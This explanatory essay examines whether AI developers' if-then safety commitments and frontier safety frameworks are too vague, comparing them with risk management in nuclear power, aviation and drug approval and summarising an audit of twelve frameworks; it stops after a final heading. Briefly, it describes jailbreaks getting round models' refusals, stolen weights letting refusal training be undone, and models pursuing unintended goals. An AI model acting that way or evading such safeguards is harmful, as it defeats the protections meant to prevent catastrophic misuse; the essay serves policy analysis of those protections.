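# Are early if-then safety commitments for AI too vague? The comparison with risk management in mature industries

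## If-then commitments and the complaint that they are not rigorous

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will hold it back until specified protections are in place. Companies publish these commitments in safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their models for dangerous capabilities and respond to the results. The three earliest are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover catastrophes, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, and leave lesser harms to other policies.

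The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily. Critics soon complained that the frameworks were vague and left out steps that nuclear engineers, aircraft makers and drug regulators treat as basic. The frameworks' best-known defender concedes most of the complaint but argues that the realistic alternative was worse.

### A worked example

That defender is Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a primer on if-then commitments in September 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He gave the general form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He added a promise to delay if necessary, by postponing the model's release or stopping further development. Karnofsky is not a neutral observer, since he helped work out the idea in 2023. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he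 also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Karnofsky's example concerns weapons of mass destruction. It starts with a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire: the level of dangerous capability that triggers the "then" part. A model crosses the threshold if its advice, comparable to what a human expert could give over weeks of conversation, would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes to the primer, he put rough figures on some of these terms. The malicious person would probably have a college education but no deep relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months available. A "substantial chance" might be anything over 10 percent. He gave no figure for "catastrophically damaging" but offered the Covid-19 pandemic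 as a reference point, citing estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output.

The 10 percent is the chance that one determined novice succeeds with the model's help. To estimate the risk of an actual attack, we would also need to know how many people would try. Karnofsky's example has no figure for that, or for how much risk the public should tolerate.

Once a model crosses the threshold, two protections become compulsory:

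- The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get such advice out of it.
- The developer may store the model only where a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run a copy.

Neither protection is enough without the other. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, or "jailbreaks", that get round the refusals. Even if no one could jailbreak a model, anyone who had its weights could undo the refusal training. A developer that cannot yet provide both protections must not deploy the model or even keep it. This part of the promise is a pause commitment, which in practice means stopping work on more capable models when the warning signs appear, before anyone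 has built a dangerous one.

It is harder to test whether a model has crossed the line. Karnofsky began with an ideal experiment that nobody could run. One group of novices would get basic equipment and the model, a second group would get the same equipment without the model, and researchers would count how many in each group succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Researchers can approximate this with laboratory tasks that use harmless substitutes, but such studies are slow and expensive. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may still be unable to, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through a whole project.

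Developers therefore try to leave a margin. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to testing its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model reached the capability it was worried about. If this worked, training could continue during testing without passing the threshold.

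Developers also need to test the protections. To test its safeguards, a developer can hire a red team, a group of people who try to make the model misbehave, and accept the safeguards only if the team fails. For security, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on guidelines from RAND, an American research institute, which match levels of security to the kinds of attacker they should stop.

Karnofsky wrote this example to be clearer than a company's policy, without the commercial and legal considerations that shape such policies. But he puts no numbers on "reliably fail" or "highly unlikely", so a reader can't tell how often the safeguards may fail before the developer has broken its promise.

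### Origin and spread

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and whose name was then ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to specify five things:

- **Limits:** which observations would indicate that it is unsafe to go on building more capable models.
- **Protections:** which present safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
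- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits and it cannot improve protections quickly.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word, and how it will avoid rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

METR credited AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky noted in the primer that the phrase "if-then commitment" came from a separate paper.

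If-then commitments appealed partly because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can accept the same promise. The doubters expect it to require little more than some testing. METR also expected the first versions to need work. It hoped that several developers would adopt policies within months, that outsiders would compare and criticise them, and that regulators could later use whatever had worked in practice. It described the policies as a first step and, after complaints from readers in October 2023, stated explicitly that they were not meant to replace regulation.

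METR foresaw the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It answered with a form of escape clause, which lets a company drop a commitment if competitors do not keep a similar one. Under METR's version, a developer could continue its own work if it had exhausted other means of stopping dangerous work elsewhere. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

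Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and thanked METR for originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to write the protections for that level before its models reached level 3.

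OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. In each category, OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying protections. OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores medium or below after protections, and may develop it further only if it scores high or below. The vocabulary was new, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes the framework as structurally similar to METR's outline.

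Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explain in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in that harm. It calls these minimums "Critical Capability Levels". Tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches one. The "then" part was looser than in the other two frameworks, because Google DeepMind listed possible protections without specifying which ones each level would require. It planned to do that in a later version.

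Four days later, sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate protections. It would go ahead with a model only if it judged that the risk remaining after protections was below those thresholds. If no protections could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

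This language is stronger than much of what the companies had written for themselves, but the Seoul text leaves them a good deal of room. A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It must explain how it chose them, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them, but it need not state a probability of harm. The commitments are voluntary. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

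According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only three of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks, ten from original signatories and one each from the smaller AI developer Magic and the chip maker Nvidia. Of the six original signatories not listed, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. The other four, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, had published no framework most of a year after the deadline.

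### Preliminary by the companies' own account

All three pioneers presented their frameworks as provisional. Anthropic called its commitments "our current best guess" and said that rapid changes of course would almost certainly be necessary. OpenAI put "Beta" in the title, described the framework as a "living document" and wrote that its thresholds from medium to critical were "speculative", because the study of catastrophic risk from advanced AI had barely begun. Dragan and colleagues called Google DeepMind's framework "exploratory" and hoped to have it fully in operation by early 2025. The companies later revised their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, up to version 3.4. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, the blogger Zvi was glad that the document existed and was open to revision, but he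 also found it "very vague".

The labels do not settle the matter, because Anthropic also made stronger claims for its policy. In the same announcement in which it spoke of a best guess, it compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product, where the aim is to "rigorously demonstrate" safety. Critics later used this comparison with mature industries against the frameworks. Anthropic also said that its board had formally approved the policy and would have to approve any change. Readers therefore had equally good grounds to treat the policy as a draft and to hold it to the standards of aviation.

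Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, pressed this complaint hardest. In October 2023 he posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that the new policies skipped the basic steps of risk management, above all stating an acceptable level of risk and searching systematically for hazards. The forum's topic page *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) also lists a post with the opposite message, *RSPs are pauses done right*. Karnofsky replied to such criticism in December 2024. He agreed that the commitments were often vague and thinly justified, and that they looked nothing like risk management in mature industries. But he thought that rigorous commitments were not available and that the likelier alternative was "essentially holding off on risk management" until the risks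 were much clearer.

Both men accept that the early frameworks fall short of what a nuclear regulator would expect. They disagree about what else the companies could have done in 2023, and about whether a vague commitment is a step towards a strict one or a way of putting it off. A company can fix a vague threshold in the next version of its framework if no model comes near it first, but if one does, the vagueness lets the company decide for itself whether the commitment applies.

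## What risk management in mature industries requires

To judge whether AI companies skipped the basic steps of risk management, we need a list of those steps. *Risk management* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization better known as ISO 31000, provides a general one. It contains no safety figures because it is meant for any organisation and any kind of risk. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and medicine have filled in the details in quite different ways.

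### The steps of ISO 31000

Suppose a company runs a plant whose cooling pumps need electricity. If the pumps stop for long, the plant releases a poisonous gas.

Under ISO 31000, the company first decides what its assessment will cover and which criteria it will use to judge the results. For safety, the main criterion is its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. This company might tolerate a serious release no more than once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. No later step can supply that figure, because engineers can measure how large a risk is but not how much risk the company should accept. If the company waits until the plant is finished, it can also choose a figure that the plant already meets.

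Next, the company lists the hazards it can find. In the 2009 edition of the standard, ISO defined risk identification as "finding, recognizing and describing risks", including their causes and possible consequences. The company can draw on past accidents, theory and expert opinion. Every later step depends on this list. If the company studies power cuts closely but never thinks of floods, its final risk estimate will be precise but too low.

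Risk analysis then establishes how likely each event is and how bad it would be. ISO allows these estimates to be numbers or descriptions, based on subjective judgement as well as measurement, so a company can follow the standard without calculating any probabilities.

In risk evaluation, the company compares the results with its criteria. An open textbook, eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, describes this as applying the criteria to determine the scale and significance of each risk. This comparison determines whether the company must act on an estimate. For example, if an engineer reports that a release will happen once in 5,000 years, the company has to act only because it had set its limit at once in 10,000 years.

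If the risk is too high, the company treats it, for example by buying another generator, keeping less of the chemical on site or closing the plant. The risk that remains afterwards is called the residual risk, and the company has to compare that with its criteria too.

The company has to monitor its protections because they can fail or wear out. ISO defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A generator that started reliably when new may not start ten years later. The company also records and reports what it has done so that people who took no part in the analysis can check it, and it consults those people throughout the process.

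A company could do all of this and still run a dangerous plant, because it sets its own criteria and might set them very low. ISO 31000 is guidance, which ISO states organisations cannot use for certification, so the obligation to reach a particular level of safety has to come from somewhere else.

### Calculating the chance of an accident

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a system will fail by combining the frequencies and probabilities of the events that lead to failure. In an example with invented numbers, the cooling plant has two backup generators, either of which can run the pumps.

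- The mains supply fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
- The first generator fails to start 1 time in 100.
- The second generator also fails to start 1 time in 100.

If the two generators fail independently, the pumps lose all power 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. That is a tenth of what the company's goal of 0.0001 allows. A full assessment would add the frequencies of all other routes to a release, such as burst pipes and broken pumps, and compare the total with the goal.

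With this method, engineers can estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened. They can start each generator a few thousand times and count the failures, instead of watching the plant for 100,000 years.

But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose both generators burn fuel from the same tank, and one in ten of each generator's failures comes from contaminated fuel that stops them both. The chance that contaminated fuel stops both is 0.001. The chance that both fail for separate reasons is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, and multiplying it by 0.1 power cuts a year gives a risk of 0.000108 a year, which is nearly eleven times the first estimate and slightly above the goal.

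A third generator on the same tank would hardly help. The chance of three separate failures is tiny, but contaminated fuel would stop all three, so the total chance of losing them all would still be just over 0.0001. The company would do better to give one of its two generators a separate fuel supply. Any shared weakness can have the same effect, such as a basement that floods or a technician who makes the same mistake on every machine.

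### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this kind of calculation on reactors. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) counts a method as probabilistic risk assessment only if it identifies the scenarios that lead to a bad outcome, estimates their frequencies and contains specified technical elements. A full assessment covers fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds as well as equipment failures. It also covers the reactor at full power, at low power and when shut down.

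In 1986 the NRC set a public health goal that defined an acceptable level of risk from nuclear plants as 0.1 percent of the other risks the public faces. To check a reactor against that goal directly, analysts would have to estimate how radiation would spread from the plant and how many people it would harm. The NRC normally uses two simpler measures instead. Core damage frequency stands in for the risk of later cancer deaths. The frequency of a large early release, in which radiation escapes before people nearby can take protective action, stands in for the risk of early deaths.

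The well-known figure for core damage is 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years for each reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met it could expect one core damage accident a century. For large early releases the figure is ten times stricter. Neither is a legal limit. They come from guidance on how the NRC responds when an operator wants to change the terms of its licence:

| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's response |
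|---|---|
| Less than 0.000001 | Considers the change, even if the operator has not calculated the plant's total |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | Considers the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 0.0001 |
| More than 0.00001 | Does not normally consider the change |

The NRC describes even the lines between these regions as "intentionally blurry", because risk models are approximate and it wants to keep its discretion. The closer a result falls to a line, the more intensively NRC staff and managers examine the request.

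Much of nuclear regulation doesn't use probabilities. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) distinguishes risk-informed rules from deterministic ones, which assess safety without considering how likely an event is. The lawyer Campbell writes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that probabilistic assessment largely complements other methods under the two older US licensing routes. In March 2026 the NRC approved a third, optional route, Part 53, which makes probabilistic assessment central. Applicants under Part 53 propose their own risk measures and targets, so no single number applies to all of them.

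### Civil aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is more specific about which failures it will tolerate. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the systems of large aircraft such as airliners, manufacturers begin with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems stopped or went wrong. They also consider combinations, since several minor failures at once can be catastrophic. They do this early and update the assessment as the design develops. The FAA accepts that this step is "necessarily qualitative".

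The engineers then grade each failure by its effects, and the grade determines how often the FAA will accept it:

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
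| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

This is a full risk tolerance, with a probability for each severity. The regulation itself states the limit in words, requiring a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA interprets that as a failure that nobody expects to happen to any aircraft of the type during its working life. For example, 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours in total. At one failure per billion flight hours, the expected number of failures is 0.09. The limit applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure, and there may be many kinds on one aircraft.

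The one-in-a-billion limit comes from rough assumptions that British regulators made for Concorde and later generalised. They wanted aircraft systems to cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours and assumed that there were at most 100 ways for the systems to cause one, so they limited each to one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. To allow for imprecision, it can also accept a calculated result up to three times the limit.

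If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability of less than one in a billion is not enough to satisfy the FAA. The agency also warns that its figures are not targets for the accident rate. The figures cover only what it calls "statistically controllable" causes, and its list of outside events that engineers must consider leaves out sabotage and other deliberate acts. That omission limits the comparison with AI, because Karnofsky's main example is a deliberate attack.

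### Rules that do not depend on probabilities

The FAA forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft would survive. They can leave out a failure only if any knowledgeable person would agree that it won't happen, and they can't use probabilities to argue this. The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that rule, the failure of both of the cooling plant's generators would count as a single failure until the company showed that they fail independently.

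Nuclear regulators have a similar principle called defence in depth. The NRC describes four layers: a plant that can withstand hazards, measures to prevent core damage if something goes wrong, containment of radioactive material if those measures fail, and protection for people nearby if the material escapes. An operator that wants to weaken one layer has to show that the layers remain reasonably balanced. The NRC also prefers equipment to procedures, and it asks operators to justify any heavy reliance on inspections or staff actions to make up for a weaker design. It values defence in depth partly as protection against kinds of failure that nobody has foreseen, which no calculation can include.

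Both regulators need such rules because their numbers are uncertain. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures is not usually precise enough for accurate estimates, and tells manufacturers to allow for this by being conservative. It considers calculating how often pilots or mechanics will make mistakes infeasible. For emergency evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of probability estimates, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation.

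Engineers cannot test every state that complex electronics and software might get into. For these systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, checking and correcting the design. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the stricter the process must be. If data is lacking because a system is new, the manufacturer adds margin and may relax it after collecting evidence in service.

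Karnofsky can fairly point out that even airliners contain risks that nobody can quantify. But engineers facing such risks have to follow a definite rule, such as the ban on single failures, rather than just promise to be careful. An outsider can check whether they have followed it.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on trials in people to judge the danger of a new medicine, because nobody can estimate it by multiplying the failure rates of the medicine's parts. A company usually starts with a few dozen volunteers, to look for dangerous effects and find a tolerable dose. It then tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and finally on several hundred to several thousand. The company must send its plans to the FDA before the first human trial, and the agency can stop a trial that looks unsafe.

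US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from adequate and well-controlled studies. In a typical controlled trial, some patients receive the drug and similar patients receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Before the trial, the company writes a protocol that fixes the number of patients, the method of analysis and the endpoint, which is the result used to judge whether the drug works, such as the number of patients who die within a year.

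Requiring the company to choose the endpoint in advance makes a false success less likely. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one measure. Naming one measure beforehand would keep the chance of an apparent success at 5 percent, but a company that tried twenty unrelated measures and reported only the best would have a 64 percent chance, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is about 0.64.

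The FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, rather than applying a general figure for acceptable risk. It will therefore accept much worse side effects from a treatment for a deadly cancer than from a headache pill. Trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. So the FDA continues to collect reports of side effects after approval, and it can require new warnings or withdraw the drug. Critics who hold AI companies to the standards of medicine are therefore asking for something like a test with a pass mark fixed in advance and an outsider to judge the result, rather than a stated probability of catastrophe.

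### Safety cases and the people who must accept them

In some industries, companies put all their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In its safety case, the cooling company would claim that a serious release will happen less than once in 10,000 years. It would support the claim with the calculation above, and the calculation with records of power cuts and generator tests. It would also need evidence that the generators are independent, such as drawings that show separate fuel tanks. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of debating whether the plant seems safe.

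In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site writes the safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses it. A reactor designer can also submit a design for assessment before anyone has chosen a site. GE-Hitachi's *Deterministic Safety Analysis* is a chapter of the preliminary safety report the company prepared for this process on the BWRX-300 reactor. The chapter analyses a fuel-handling accident and the limiting faults that could occur while the reactor is running. GE-Hitachi states that it has not yet covered faults in the fuel pool or accidents that damage the core, so assessors know what is missing.

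American regulators mostly use other names for these documents, but there too someone outside the company makes the decision. An operator that asks the NRC to change its licence must justify its methods and data, and NRC staff then decide based on their own review of the whole application. If other experts have already examined the risk assessment, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* says that its reviewers can concentrate on the main assumptions and on the areas that worried those experts. The NRC also maintains its own risk models of all operating US plants. Aircraft makers likewise need the FAA to find that a design complies with the rules, although the FAA delegates some of this work to the manufacturers' employees. Under a voluntary safety framework, by contrast, an AI company makes the final decision itself.

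Independent review needs staff and political support, and the US government is now changing how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works. President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of its regulations in May 2025. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal of July 2026 that combines 17 sets of changes. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said they would remove "unnecessary conservatism". In a separate rule, the NRC allowed companies to reuse test data from reactor projects run by the energy and defence departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the agency's assurance that it will still review every application independently. It also reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, was concerned that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace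 them with "interns and fellows".

The NRC is also narrowing one of its internal checks, an expert committee that advises it on reactor safety. Congress established the committee in 1957 under the NRC's predecessor. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the agency published a rule in November 2026 that limits the committee to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, and ends its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

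## The kinds of vagueness in published commitments, and how common each is

Aviation rules forbid building an airliner that one failed part could bring down, and anyone can look them up. It is often much harder to say what would violate an AI company's safety framework. Critics call these frameworks vague, but they use the word for several different faults, and fixing one may not help with the others.

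Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) separate some of these faults in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The rubric covers whether a company's wording is clear, whether the company has left out anything important, and whether it explains its reasons. Many published commitments have two more faults: wording that leaves the company free not to act, and clauses that let it lower or drop what it has promised.

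### Five separate faults

Most of the examples below come from frameworks in force in October 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues quoted and scored twelve of them for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Some thresholds depend on words with no measure. Google DeepMind, in the third version of its framework, ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe", so two careful readers could interpret the thresholds quite differently. OpenAI is more exact. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when an advance as large as the one between its models o1 and o3 takes a fifth of the time that such progress took in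 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. Protections can also lack a measure, as when Meta promises to reduce some risks to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

Other commitments have a threshold but no specific protections to go with it. Google DeepMind plans an "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" but doesn't say what the mitigations will be. Several companies were more specific about lower levels of danger than about higher ones. Anthropic never clearly defined its level 4 safeguards. OpenAI described its security measures in detail for models with "High" capability, but not for those with "Critical" capability. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, set out safeguards against misuse for its first three levels but not for the fourth.

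When a commitment leaves the company discretion, the company may understand its threshold and protection well and still have no obligation to act. xAI wrote that if certain risks were "material and unjustifiable", it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Even if everyone agreed that the risks met that description, xAI could leave the system running without breaking its commitment. Companies also keep discretion by reserving the final decision for themselves. OpenAI wrote in its framework that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Its leaders can decide without their safety advisory group, although the board can reverse their decisions.

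A company can avoid all of these faults and still give no reason to think its protection is enough. It would also have to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with its risk tolerance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year would try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, that 10 percent of them would succeed if nothing stopped them, and that the safeguards fail against 1 percent of them. The model would then contribute to 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one in 50 years. A critic could dispute each of those numbers. The company would also need to state whether one attack in 50 years is tolerable. Google DeepMind declined to set such a limit for models that might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It called its thresholds for those models exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria".

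Finally, a company may reserve the right not to keep a commitment. Anthropic's second policy contained an escape clause under which it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor took fewer precautions. A right to revise the policy is broader, because the company can use it without meeting a stated condition. If the company does revise its policy, outsiders can only ask for a record of what changed and why. Anthropic publishes one, but Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why.

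Some companies define their thresholds relative to other available models, which can let them avoid their commitments. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it may never apply if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with "widely available" ones. Stelling and colleagues point out that under such standards, a company that lowers its own precautions also lowers the baseline for everyone else. They also report a concern from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

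### Two invented commitments

To see that these faults are separate, consider two companies that each have only one of them.

Company A promises: "If a model answers more than 70 percent of the questions on a named biology test correctly, we will not release it until a hired red team gets past its refusals in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. We will not change this rule."

Company B promises: "If a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon, we will withdraw it within a day. Five outside biologists will decide what counts as meaningful, and we cannot change this rule without their consent. We chose withdrawal because no safeguard we have tested has kept out a determined red team."

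Anyone with the test results can tell whether Company A has kept its promise. But the company has given no reason for choosing 70 percent or 1 in 100, and 1 in 100 is a poor choice. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 100 chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Company A could therefore keep its promise and still provide little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

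Company B's threshold is loose, since nobody can predict where the biologists will set it and a new group might set it elsewhere. But the promise still binds the company, because the company doesn't decide what "meaningful" means. American aviation regulation works in much the same way. It requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", and the regulator decides what that means.

Company B could improve its promise by adding a number, while Company A has numbers but needs to justify them. Karnofsky's worked example has both problems to some extent. Its threshold includes a number, but it gives none for the safeguards or the remaining risk.

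Outside judges can make up for loose wording only if they are independent and their decisions bind the company. If Company B's own managers decided what was meaningful, the same words would require very little of it.

### How Anthropic's escape clause widened

Escape clauses have existed for as long as the frameworks have. METR's September 2023 outline included one, but only as a last resort, and a developer that used it would have had to admit this to the authorities.

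Under its first policy, published a week earlier, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency" (quoted in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI). Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Hardly any ordinary competitor would have met that description.

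The second version was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and no catastrophe had to be close, so a respectable competitor with somewhat weaker security might qualify. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR had wanted a developer to try other remedies before lowering its safeguards, whereas Anthropic promised to seek regulation afterwards.

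Anthropic justified the clause by arguing that if someone else had already created the danger, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Even if this is true of each company, it can be a bad rule for all of them, because small increases can add up to a large one. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its contribution was small even when it wasn't.

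The clause was in a footnote, but in principle it made every commitment in the policy conditional. Many readers still seem to have taken the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It had also set a high standard for future protections that it could lower if competitors lagged behind. It now sets a lower standard and will exceed it only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

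### An audit of twelve frameworks

Examples like these can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is. To find that out, someone has to read every framework against the same list of questions. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria on 12 frameworks, which makes 780 separate scores. They took the criteria from an earlier paper that adapted risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI, and sorted them into four equally weighted dimensions:

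- **Risk identification:** whether the company covers the known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it states a risk tolerance and turns it into measurable thresholds for dangerous capabilities and for protections.
- **Risk treatment:** whether it specifies its protections, shows that they work and keeps checking them.
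- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

A framework that doesn't mention a subject scores 0 percent on that criterion. One with a structured approach but important gaps scores 50, and only an exemplary one scores 100. A company that "may consider" a step scores lower than one that promises to take it. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the reasons for it.

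The audit covers the frameworks available in October 2025, including Anthropic's version 2.2, from May of that year, and OpenAI's second version, from April. Its scores for Google DeepMind and xAI reflect the new versions those companies published during the audit. It excludes Anthropic's third version, which came out in February 2026, and the original frameworks of 2023. The audit therefore measures what companies had written after two years of criticism and revision, and doesn't directly test Campos's original complaint.

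Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still score only 51 percent.

| Dimension | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
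| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The 28 percent for risk analysis and evaluation looks like an error. It is the same as OpenAI's total for that dimension, but no single company had the best score on every criterion. Combining the highest scores in the paper's appendix using the paper's weights gives about 39 percent, which would raise the overall figure from 51 to about 54 percent.

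Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from banking or aviation, while good ways to analyse AI risk may not exist yet. Risk analysis still has the lowest best-practice score after the correction, which supports their view. But the correction also doubles the gap between that score and the median, from 11 to 22 points, so a typical company could have borrowed more from its peers than the table shows.

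It is also unclear how hard the best practices would be to keep. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers. The leaders may have something to learn from those companies, or it may be easier for a company to publish a strict promise when it is far from having to act on it.

### How common each fault is

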